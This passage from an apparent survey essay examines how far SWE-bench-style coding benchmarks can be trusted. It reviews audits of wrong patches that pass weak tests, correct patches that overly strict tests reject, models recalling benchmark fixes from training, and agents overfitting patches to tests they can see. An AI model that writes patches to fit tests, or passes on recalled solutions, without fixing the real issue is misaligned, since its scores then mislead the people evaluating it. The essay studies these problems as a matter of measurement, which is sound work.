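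In one case, the mathematics library SymPy raised an error when creating a point with real coordinates while automatic evaluation was off, wrongly reporting that the coordinates were imaginary. A repair tool's patch stopped the error by skipping the check whenever evaluation was off. PatchDiff generated a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the reference patch correctly rejects but the tool's patch accepts.

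A divergent patch isn't necessarily wrong, so Wang and colleagues checked a sample of 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. One of the undecided patches fixed an error that had stopped the plotting library Matplotlib from saving figures to a file. A figure loaded from the file still has its canvas, the object that draws it, with the reference patch but not with the tool's patch. It's unclear from the issue which behavior is right.

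The wrong share of the sample is therefore at least 22 of 77 (28.6%) and at most 73 of 77 (94.8%). Wang and colleagues used the lower figure to estimate how much wrong patches had inflated the tools' scores:

1. If 28.6% of all 260 divergent patches are wrong, that makes about 74.
2. Another 23 patches failed the wider developer suite without PatchDiff flagging them, which brings the total to about 97.
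3. This is about 11% of the 877 passing patches.
4. Each of the three tools attempted 500 tasks, so 97 wrong patches in 1,500 attempts add about 6.5 points to the average score.

Their abstract gives the inflation as 6.2 points and their main text as 6.4, a negligible difference. How one treats the 51 undecided patches affects the result much more, so the table repeats the calculation for three ways of treating them.

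| Treatment of the 51 undecided patches | Wrong share of the sample | Wrong share of all 877 patches | Inflation in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 28.6% | 11% | 6.5 |
| Leave them out | 84.6% | 28% | 16 |
| Count them as wrong | 94.8% | 31% | 18 |

A larger sample wouldn't narrow this range much. Wang and colleagues put the sampling error at about 9 points either way, but the undecided patches account for a gap of 66 points. The published estimate is thus close to a minimum. Without extrapolating, they showed that 79 of the 877 patches (9%) were wrong. Of these, 68 failed the wider suite and the other 11 were found in the hand-checked sample.

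### UTBoost

Wrong patches can also pass because the harness parses the test logs incorrectly. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 345 patches that SWE-bench wrongly passed because of log-parsing errors or missing tests. The patches came from the December 2024 leaderboards for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench that partly overlaps with Verified.

SWE-bench's parser made this mistake because it was written for logs that put each test's name and result on the same line. Some Django tests print their name on one line, and a description and the result on the next. For one of these, the parser recorded the description, "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. Yu, Zhu and colleagues fixed the parser, which changed the recorded tests for 164 of the 300 Lite tasks and 271 of the 500 Verified tasks. But few verdicts changed. The corrected parser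 rejected 64 patches on Lite and 79 on Verified that the old one had passed.

To look for missing tests, they had GPT-4o write new ones and ran them on the reference patches and the agents' patches. Where the results differed, two of the authors decided whether the original tests had been inadequate. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests. In one, a function in the plotting library seaborn had to handle missing data in two columns. The original test removed the same rows from both columns, so a patch could pass even though it raised an error when only one column had missing data.

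The new tests rejected 170 of 599 passing patches on Lite (28.4%) and 92 of 584 on Verified (15.7%). Both totals include only patches for tasks that Yu, Zhu and colleagues had already found to have weak tests, so the percentages would be much lower among all passing patches.

### SWE-ABS

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) aim their new tests more precisely. Their system, described in *SWE-ABS*, strengthens a task's tests in four steps:

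1. A language model writes extra tests, using the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests. It loosens any that depend on incidental details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message.
2. A program works out which lines in the same function or class affect the changed lines or depend on them. If the tests never run some of these lines, the model writes tests that do.
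3. The model alters the reference patch to create plausible wrong patches that still pass SWE-bench's tests. Three language-model verdicts, decided by majority, settle whether each altered patch is relevant to the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the reference patch.
4. If a wrong patch passes the new tests, the model writes another test that rejects it. If an altered patch that behaves like the reference fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

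The last two steps are necessary because a test can run a line of code without checking what the line does. One task involves changing how Django passes a password to PostgreSQL, a database system. The new code must put the password in an environment variable, which can hold only text, so the reference patch converts the password to text first. The original test uses the password "secret", which is already text, so it can't detect whether a patch makes the conversion. Twenty-five patches passed without making it. The strengthened tests use a password that isn't text, such as a number, and all 25 patches fail.

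Yu, Cao and colleagues ran their tests on 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%, and the average resolution rate fell by 14.6 points. (They had first repaired added tests that were too strict in 53 tasks. With those tasks left as they were in SWE-bench, the count is 1,683, or 15.2%.)

They also ran UTBoost's tests on the same patches and measured the effect of their own system stage by stage. The table shows how much the result depends on the effort put into the tests. The middle two percentages are calculated from the drops in resolution rate they reported.

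| Tests added to SWE-bench's own | Share of the 11,041 patches rejected |
|---|---|
| UTBoost | 1.0% |
| SWE-ABS, initial tests only | 14.0% |
| SWE-ABS, with tests for lines not yet run | 15.4% |
| SWE-ABS, complete | 19.8% |

The drop in score also depends on which language model is used to write the tests. On 50 of the tasks, tests written with GPT-5 lowered the average score by 19.4 points, and tests written with GLM-4.7 lowered it by 15.9.

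Yu, Cao and colleagues describe all 2,184 rejected patches as semantically incorrect, but they inspected only 100 of them, which they sorted by type of error. Logic errors made up 47% of this sample and incomplete fixes 35%, though the slides for their 2026 conference talk give 46% and 29%. Neither version has a category for patches that might be correct, whereas Wang and colleagues put two thirds of their sample in such a category.

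The password example shows why such a category might be needed. As Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise it, the issue doesn't mention passwords that aren't text. A reviewer could reasonably say that Django should handle them anyway, or that nobody asked for it. Shen and colleagues had the same difficulty with the Django patches that their stricter tests rejected.

### Google's internal bugs

The previous audits all use public Python projects. *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (Rondon, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent called Passerine on 178 bugs from Google's own code, which is written in several languages. The agent ran 20 times on each bug, using the model Gemini 1.5 Pro. Three of the researchers then judged whether the patches that passed the tests were equivalent to the developers' fix, and labeled the equivalent ones "valid".

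| Type of bug | Bugs | With a test-passing patch | With a valid patch | Test-passing patches but no valid one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors and similar faults, found by sanitizers | 50 | 39 (78%) | 31 (62%) | 8 of 39 (21%) |
| Tests that fail when run in a certain order | 50 | 34 (68%) | 12 (24%) | 22 of 34 (65%) |
| Bugs reported by people | 78 | 20 (25.6%) | 14 (17.9%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

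The gap is largest for tests that fail when run in a certain order, because the evaluation checks only the order given in the bug report. A patch can therefore pass even if the test still fails in other orders. Rondon and colleagues suggest trying more orders.

The agent produced test-passing patches for only 20 of the bugs reported by people, and for 6 of those 20, none of the patches was valid. That is a higher proportion than for the sanitizer bugs. The paper calls the gap between test-passing and valid patches small for bugs reported by people, but it is only small in percentage points (7.7) because so few of these bugs had a test-passing patch.

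These figures are counts of bugs, not patches, so they can't be used to work out what share of the test-passing patches were wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also an old model, and a newer one might have a smaller gap.

### Why the estimates differ

*SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark that asks for machine-checked proofs, used an automated auditor to write tests that the reference patch passes and the agent's patch fails. The auditor succeeded for 26.8% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a much lower rate for repairs to short programs from programming contests. The contest site's official judge, which runs a fuller set of hidden tests, rejected only 4 of 216 test-passing patches.

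| Audit | Patches examined | Extra check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 251, from one agent | Comparison with the reference patch by hand | 78 blamed on weak tests (31%) |
| Aleithan | The same 251 | New labels | 62 blamed on weak tests (25%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 877, from three tools | All developer tests | 68 failed (7.8%) |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | Generated tests | 260 differed from the reference patch (29.6%) |
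| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | All developer tests, plus a hand-checked sample | About 11% wrong, if the undecided patches are correct |
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues | 584, for 26 Verified tasks with weak tests | Generated tests | 92 failed (15.7%) |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041, from 30 agents | Generated tests aimed at gaps | 2,184 failed (19.8%) |
| *SWE-Proof* | Patches that passed SWE-bench Verified | Generated tests aimed at each patch | 26.8% differed from the reference patch |
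| *Precise Debugging Benchmark* | 216 contest repairs | Official hidden tests | 4 failed (1.9%) |

Much of the variation comes from the evidence each team required to call a patch wrong. The two audits that count any difference from the reference patch report 26.8% and 29.6%. SWE-ABS tries to loosen tests that depend on incidental details and reports 19.8%. Wang and colleagues count a divergent patch as wrong only if they are sure it breaks a requirement, and they estimate 11%.

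The strength of the added tests matters at least as much. On the same 11,041 patches, stronger tests raised the share rejected from 1% to 20%. Tools differ less, with the rejected share of passing patches ranging from 15.5% to 21.1% among the five top-ranked agents in that audit. The kind of task also matters. Fewer wrong repairs get through on contest problems, because these problems state exactly what a program must do and their tests are designed to catch wrong solutions.

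Some alarming figures measure gaps in the tests and reveal little about the patches that tools submit. *Probe to Generate* (2026) reports that for 385 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (77%), at least one deliberately altered program passed the tests. *Veritas* (2026) examines DeepSWE, a benchmark with hand-written tests. For 36 of 106 tasks, the reference patch still received full marks after the researchers deleted one of its separate changes. Such gaps inflate a tool's score only if the tool submits a wrong patch that the tests fail to catch.

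Wu and colleagues decline to pool such results into one rate, and I think they are right. Averaging the rows in the table above would mix shares of different populations. It would also combine counts of patches that differ from the reference with counts of patches that somebody judged wrong.

### Do stronger tests change the ranking?

The share of passing patches that are wrong varies between tools, so stronger tests can change the tools' ranking as well as lower their scores. On SWE-bench Verified, an Amazon agent led another agent, devlo, by 55.0% to 54.2%. After the corrections by Yu, Zhu and colleagues, Amazon's agent lost seven passing patches and devlo lost three, leaving both at 53.6%. Of the 45 agents on that leaderboard, 11 changed position, as did 18 of the 44 on SWE-bench Lite.

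SWE-ABS produced larger changes. These were the five leading agents before the new tests:

| Agent | Original score | Score with SWE-ABS | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1st to 5th |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2nd to 1st |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 3rd to 8th |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 4th to 3rd |
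| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 5th to 6th |

All 30 agents changed position, but that sounds more dramatic than it is. The top five had been only 2.4 points apart, or 12 tasks out of 500, so a few rejected patches could reorder them. Even UTBoost's tests, which rejected 1% of the patches, changed the positions of 24 agents. A better measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

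Here *n* is the number of agents and *d* is how many places each one moved. A value of 1 means the order stayed the same. The correlation was 0.98 with UTBoost's tests and 0.82 with SWE-ABS's. For 30 agents without ties, these correlations correspond to typical moves of about two and five places. Stronger tests therefore change the ranking as well as the scores, mostly among agents whose scores were already close.

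Patches of unknown correctness can also leave the ranking of two repair methods undecided. Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, proposes calculating the largest and smallest possible difference between the methods by trying every possible verdict on those patches. The comparison is decided if one method leads in every case, and open otherwise.

Wang and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this calculation. The "highest" column below removes only the patches that failed the wider developer suite, and the "lowest" column also removes every other patch that PatchDiff flagged.

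| Tool | Original score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 57.0% | 42.2% |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 55.6% | 39.4% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 49.2% | 37.2% |

The ranking is the same in every column, but LearnByInteract's lead over OpenHands shrinks from 7.2 points to 2.2 if all the doubtful patches are wrong. If OpenHands' doubtful patches were all correct and LearnByInteract's all wrong, OpenHands would lead by 9.8 points. That is very unlikely, but the tests can't rule it out, so they don't settle which system produces more correct patches.

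Nafis also proves that more testing can only move the difference between two tools towards the value it would have if every unknown patch were wrong, because tests can only prove patches wrong. For these two tools, that value is a 2.2-point lead for LearnByInteract, so more tests could confirm its lead but could never establish one for OpenHands. If the value is zero, no amount of testing can establish a lead for either tool.

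This happened in one of Nafis's own comparisons of methods for choosing among candidate patches. Test campaigns that used 34.7 hours of computing didn't settle the comparison. Re-running copies of the developers' fixes for another 0.8 hours did, because it showed that some patches recorded as failures were correct.

### What would settle the rate

A better estimate would start from a random sample of all test-passing patches by current tools. Wang and colleagues hand-checked only a sample of the patches that PatchDiff had flagged, and their estimate assumes that the 594 patches flagged by neither of their checks are all correct. If about 20% of test-passing patches are wrong, measuring that rate to within 3 percentage points would take a sample of about 680. The sample would need to be larger if many of its patches address the same issues, because one gap in the tests can let through many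 similar wrong patches, like the 25 that mishandled passwords.

Each patch would then need both tests and a review. The wider developer suite and generated tests can supply concrete inputs on which a patch fails. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), which audits 2,265 tasks from the training collection SWE-Gym, sets a useful standard by accepting a suspected error only after reproducing it by running code. People who know the project would still have to decide whether each failing input is legitimate and what the right result is. They would also have to review the patches that pass every test.

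Maintainers could probably settle many cases that outside researchers can't, such as whether a reloaded Matplotlib figure should keep its canvas. Some questions may have no answer because the project never had a rule. The estimate of how many patches are wrong would then be a range, with the undecidable patches counted as correct at one end and wrong at the other.

Replacing the reviewers with language models would be cheaper but could distort the comparison between tools. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested such judges on patches from 35 agents, using SWE-bench's pass/fail results as the reference. On the same tasks, the judges accepted failed patches from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed patches from the worse half. An audit that relied on these judges would tend to miss a larger share of the wrong patches from the strongest tools.

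## How many correct patches do the tests reject?

Tests can also reject a correct patch, and this error is harder to prove than accepting a wrong one. One wrong output is enough to show that an accepted patch is wrong. But as Aggarwal and Hu point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a failed test shows that a patch is wrong only if the task required what the test checks, and someone has to decide whether it did.

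### How a correct patch can fail

The booking program's patch E gives the right answer for every date range. Suppose the developers had put their own fix in a new function, `inclusive_days`, and their test called that function. E would fail the test because it corrects the existing function and doesn't create `inclusive_days`.

Much the same thing happened in a SWE-bench Verified task from Pylint. The issue asks for Pylint's diagram-drawing tool to read Python's type hints and show each attribute's type. The developers' test file imports `get_annotation`, a helper function from their fix that the issue never names. A patch that reads the hints correctly but has no function by that name fails at the import, before any of the file's tests can run. OpenAI calls such tests "narrow" because they enforce one way of writing the fix.

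Narrow tests can also require a particular message or value. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes a Django issue where the task is to deprecate a feature called `length_is`, so that programs using it get a warning. The test requires the exact wording of the developers' warning, which the issue doesn't give. In another Django issue, a date field crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The test requires the repaired field to return the text "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu note that a fix could return the submitted values instead, as the field already does for other invalid dates.

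"Wide" tests check features that the description leaves out. SymPy's `nthroot_mod` function solves equations of the form *x*ⁿ = *a* mod *p*. If *p* divides *a*, 0 is a solution, but the function didn't return it. The developers' pull request fixed this and two other issues in the same function, and its tests cover all three. The SWE-bench task describes only the missing zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often added the zero correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

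Problems in the test environment can also cause correct patches to fail. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes several such cases in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of larger tasks designed as a successor to Verified. The test runner skipped one test because the environment lacked a program the test needed, and the harness counted the skip as a failure. On other tasks, the harness launched as many as 128 test processes at once and crashed before running any tests.

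Hidden tests can be fair. *Relic* (2026) distinguishes hidden test cases from hidden requirements. If a task asks for a program that reads JSON and CSV files, a hidden test can use any valid JSON file, but it shouldn't require the program to read YAML. Many real cases are less clear, because a competent programmer is expected to infer some requirements from the existing code, such as which type of error to raise.

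### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks, out of 500 in SWE-bench Verified, that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they found. The task counts below follow from the percentages OpenAI reports.

| Main problem | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
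|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks, out of 500, that OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them. An unfair test is one reason a model might keep failing. If none of the other 362 tasks had a serious problem, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, since a test that accepts o3's patches may still reject other correct ones.

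Two studies of all 500 tasks show how strongly this selection affects the rate. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) compared each issue with the pull request behind the task and looked for mismatches, such as a pull request that also fixed other issues. It found mismatches in 41.2% of the 34 tasks that no agent on the leaderboard had solved, and in 5.7% of those that more than 100 agents had solved. Aggarwal and Hu looked for tests that go beyond the description. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions had solved, and 5% of those that at least 90% of them had solved.

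### Estimates for all 500 tasks

Epoch AI's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) gives a lower estimate, that roughly 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed. Brand and Denain inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading submissions had solved, and judged 14 (35%) invalid because the description was unclear or the tests were too restrictive. Applying that rate to all 85 unsolved tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark, and including tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved raises this to 10%.

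That range lies below the 16.4% that OpenAI's audit implies even if every unaudited task is sound. The selection of tasks doesn't explain the gap, because all five leading submissions had failed Brand and Denain's 40 tasks, so flaws should be at least as common among them as among OpenAI's 138. The reviewers must have judged differently, although Brand and Denain say they were deliberately strict. For example, they counted one task as invalid because its issue mentions only negative hours while the tests also cover negative minutes, though many programmers would consider those tests fair.

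Wang, Xu and He found mismatches in 68 of the 500 tasks (13.6%), but not all of these would make the tests reject a correct patch. In 30 of them, the developers' own fix was incomplete or introduced a new bug. The researchers called an issue incomplete only if a maintainer had asked for the missing information or later agreed to change the request. They found only one task whose tests required exact wording that the issue didn't give.

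Aggarwal and Hu had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judge every task. The models saw the description and the tests, but not the rest of the code or the reference patch. Each had to decide whether the fail-to-pass tests would accept every correct fix that a competent developer who knew the project and had read the issue might write. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task only if both models answered no, which happened for 117 tasks, or 23.4%.

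To measure the models' accuracy, Aggarwal and Hu also gave them 206 tasks whose answers were already known from human reviews and agents' results. The models flagged 100 of the 112 tasks with overly strict tests (89.3%) and 4 of the 94 sound ones (4.3%). If they made errors at the same rates on the whole benchmark, the true share of tasks with overly strict tests would be:

(23.4% − 4.3%) / (89.3% − 4.3%) = 22.5%

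So the two kinds of error would nearly cancel out. But the 206 tasks were clear cases, and the models may do worse on borderline ones.

| Source | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently | 59.4% flawed |
| Brand and Denain | 40 tasks that five submissions failed | 35% flawed; 5–10% estimated for all 500 |
| Wang, Xu and He | All 500 tasks | 13.6% with a mismatch between issue and pull request |
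| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 tasks | 23.4% with overly strict tests |

Wu and colleagues also cite an inspection of SWE-bench Lite that found 10% of its issues lacked necessary information, such as a name or an exact string.

All these figures are shares of tasks. They don't give the share of failed patches that were correct, because a task can have an unfair test even if most of the patches submitted for it are wrong.

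### Regrading the failed patches

METR's maintainer review measured something closer to that share. Of the 27 issues, 1 (4%) had a valid patch among those that failed the tests. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 18%.

Aggarwal and Hu checked many more patches by loosening the tests. They took 2,186 patches that the top 30 submissions had produced for flagged tasks. Each patch had failed a fail-to-pass test without breaking a regression test. Claude Opus 5.5 edited each task's tests to remove requirements that the task description didn't specify. Aggarwal and Hu kept an edited test suite only if the unrepaired code still failed it, and the reference patch and the patches that had already resolved the task passed it. Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) passed the edited tests.

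Some of those patches are probably wrong, since loosening a test lets more patches through. In one Pylint task, the loosened test accepts any absolute path that contains the program's name, including paths that the issue gives no reason to use. To see how much loosening alone could explain, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 120 of the 417 patches that had failed (29%) passed the loosened tests. Most of the 120 came from five tasks. In four of those, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

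In another comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 could decline to change the tests, and it didn't see the judges' comments. It declined for all 79 unflagged tasks. It loosened the tests for 82 of 108 flagged tasks, which let 49% of their failed patches pass. These results are weaker evidence for the flags than they seem, because the model was also one of the two judges and was partly repeating its own verdicts.

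If all 1,331 patches were correct, each submission would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points. Based on the average success rates that Aggarwal and Hu report, each submission left about 127 tasks unresolved, so these patches would make up roughly a third of the failures. Aggarwal and Hu treat the gains as an upper bound. METR's 4% is far lower, but it comes from a few dozen patches in three projects. Those projects don't include Django, the source of nearly half the tasks in Verified. The share of failures that are false rejections is therefore very uncertain.

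The effect on rankings is easier to check. When Wang, Xu and He removed their 68 mismatched tasks, scores rose by 2.8 points on average and 84 of 131 agents changed position, but most moved only one or two places. Crediting every patch that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests would move 28 of the 30 submissions by up to ten places, but some of that movement would come from credit for wrong patches.

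### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The public part of that benchmark has 731 tasks. Their descriptions include written requirements and the names of any new functions, which should prevent problems like the one with `get_annotation`. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of these tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

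An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher then judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 tasks. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

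In both percentages, OpenAI included tasks with low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature and can therefore accept incomplete patches. So neither percentage is a false-rejection rate. The last row below subtracts the tasks whose main problem was low coverage.

| Share of the 731 tasks | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Judged broken | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Mainly low-coverage tests | 4.1% | 9.4% |
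| Mainly other problems | 23.3% | 24.7% |

The two reviews nearly agree once tasks with low-coverage tests are excluded. A correct patch can fail the remaining tasks because their tests are too strict, or because their descriptions omit a requirement or suggest the wrong behaviour. In one task, the description shows a line of text beginning with one space, but the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the description exactly will fail.

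Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, released a revised version in October 2026. Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and Reflection AI, report that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. The table groups these 480 tasks by their main defect.

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
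| Fault in the harness or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests check too little, or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away the solution or test details | 18 | 4 |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 |

The first two rows total 156 tasks, or 21% of the benchmark, which is close to the result of OpenAI's reviews without low-coverage tests. The number of harness and environment faults is weaker evidence of false rejections. For 223 of the tasks with these faults, the only individual change was to files used in grading, often to stop the harness from running unrelated tests. Such a change can prevent a false rejection, but it doesn't show that one had occurred.

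When the instructions omitted a behaviour that the tests checked, Dan and colleagues added it to the instructions rather than loosening the tests. When the tests themselves were at fault, they usually discarded the task. One task was to write a program that lists the applications on a Mac. The instructions led agents to report an application's name as "Sample.app", while the hidden test required "Sample". No agent set-up had solved this task. After Dan and colleagues added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems they tested solved it.

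To check edits from their engineers' review, they gave the new instructions to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, and kept an edit only if this engineer's code passed the hidden tests. Passing shows that the instructions are sufficient for one competent reader, but another reader might still write a correct patch that fails the tests.

Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. Wu and colleagues note that adding explicit requirements also changes what a benchmark measures. An agent given complete instructions no longer has to discover the details that an ordinary bug report leaves out.

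### Memorised solutions

A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the developers' fix from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from Django, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1 or 4.2.

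OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about the Verified tasks, changing its approach over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some fixes or descriptions. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a Django fix, including the new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

An unfair test can therefore fail a model that solves the issue from its description and pass one that remembers the official fix. The difference between their scores then partly measures how much of the project's later history each model saw in training. But passing such a test doesn't prove memorisation, because an agent can also guess the detail missing from the description or infer it from the surrounding code.

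Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured more systematically how much models remember of Verified. They showed four models each issue a piece at a time, without the code, and had people check whether the answers contained details the models hadn't yet been shown. Every model revealed such details on more than 65% of tasks and recalled part of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%.

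They also disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, and rearranging and rewriting code without changing what it did. The models' success rates on Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same changes didn't lower success rates on tasks newer than the models, so the disguise itself probably didn't make the tasks harder. The fall on Verified covers every kind of task, so it doesn't show how often a model recalled the particular detail that an unfair test required.

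### False rejections from added tests

Tests added to catch wrong patches can also reject correct ones. A language model that writes tests from the reference patch may treat one of the developers' incidental choices as a requirement. The reference patch will pass such a test, so running the test on that patch won't reveal the problem.

SWE-ABS tries to loosen such tests automatically, but it missed some. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected its output for all 500 tasks and found 53 with added tests that still depended on details of the reference patch. They revised or removed the offending checks. They call this 10.6% a false-negative rate, but it is the share of tasks that needed correction, not of correct patches that the tests rejected.

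Even after correction, those 53 tasks account for 501 of the 2,184 patches that SWE-ABS rejected, or 23%, and those rejections are only as reliable as the corrections.

Sometimes it is unclear whether an added test is too strict or the description is incomplete. *TestJack* (2026) audits coding benchmarks by writing extra tests. It calls a requirement ambiguous if the description doesn't state it and most models that passed the original tests ignore it. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE have incomplete descriptions. The rule is easy to apply, but models trained on similar data may all overlook something that a maintainer would consider obvious.

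Correct patches that differ from the reference can expose an overly strict test. In *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, one task is to make a program accept descriptions in a second text format. The original tests also required the program to convert descriptions from the old format to the new one, which wasn't part of the task. After the benchmark's developers removed that requirement, three patches by a Claude Opus model passed. In another task, they made the tests stricter, and the new tests caught a patch that cleaned up most of the code it was supposed to change but missed five places.

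## What changes when the repair tool can see or write the tests?

Most repair agents run tests while they work and edit the code until the tests pass. Passing a test that helped choose the patch is weaker evidence that the fix works than passing a held-out test, as was already true of repair tools before LLMs. Wu and colleagues add that the final record should still include the tests the tool used, provided the evaluator labels them as such.

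Repeated attempts make a passing test weaker evidence of a correct fix, even if the tool never reads the test. Suppose a tool attempts 100 bugs. It repairs 50 correctly on the first attempt and can produce only wrong patches for the other 50, and each wrong patch has an independent 5% chance of passing the test. With one attempt per bug, about 2.5 wrong patches pass, which is 5% of all passing patches. With up to ten attempts, each of the other 50 bugs has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting a wrong patch that passes. About 20 wrong patches then pass, which is 29% of the 70 passing patches.

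A tool that can read the test can write a patch to fit it, like the booking program's patch C, which handles only the dates in the target test. If a model writes both the patch and the test, one misunderstanding can make both wrong. For example, a model might wrongly assume that a range from 1 March to 1 March is 0 days long. Its patch would return 0 for that range and its test would require 0, so the patch would pass that test and could also pass the two supplied ones.

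### What tools gain from running tests

Running tests during the search can still lead to more correct patches. *ReProAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes tests to reproduce reported bugs. When a repair loop used these tests as feedback, it repaired 120 bugs instead of 99 on SWE-bench Lite, and 226 instead of 194 on SWE-bench Verified. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) reports a similar gain for Agentless, a repair system that generates many patches and uses tests to choose one. With a small set of relevant regression tests and some model-written tests, Agentless resolved 9.4% to 12.9% more issues.

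How many issues a repair tool resolves depends heavily on the quality of its tests. In *TDFlow*, Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025) gave their repair system the developers' tests that SWE-bench normally hides, and it resolved 94.3% of the Verified tasks they could run. When the system had to write its own tests, it resolved 68.0%. The 94.3% isn't comparable to an ordinary SWE-bench score, because the system was scored on the same tests it used to find its patches. But it also resolved 93.3% of the issues where all the tests it wrote failed on the faulty code and passed with the reference patch. Han and colleagues conclude that writing good tests is now the main obstacle. Issues that are easy to write tests for may also be easier to fix, so better tests might help less on the remaining issues.

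Bad tests can make repair worse. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) reports that an agent resolved fewer issues when any of three specialised test generators replaced its own way of reproducing bugs. Part of the loss came from issues where the generated test failed even with the correct fix, which could mislead the agent.

Telling agents to write more or fewer tests may have little effect on how many issues they resolve. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on the 500 Verified tasks under their usual instructions and under new ones, which told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write new test files and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to. With the new instructions, GPT-5.2 resolved 27 issues it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously resolved, so its total stayed at 359.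 Gemini resolved 5 fewer, Kimi 13 fewer and DeepSeek 9 fewer.

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the results don't show that tests are useless. For Kimi, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Agents that wrote no test files could still run the project's existing tests and short checks of their own. The test files contained more statements that print values than assertions that check them, so agents seem to use these files largely to see what the program does.

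### When a tool revises its patch to pass

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how reliable a pass on a model-written test is. The study used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o on the 449 tasks of TDD-Bench Verified, which come from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, one program used a model to write a patch, and another used the same model to write a test from the issue and the old code. The study then ran every patch that passed this test through the withheld evaluation, which consisted of the developers' tests for the fix and the relevant regression tests.

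A patch that failed the model-written test went into a loop. The model received the test, the error logs and the functions the patch had changed, and chose whether to edit the code or the test. The loop stopped when the test failed on the old code and passed on the new code, or after 15 rounds.

| Model | Stage | Passed the model-written test | Of these, failed the withheld evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
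| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First patch | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After the loop | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | First patch | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | After the loop | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

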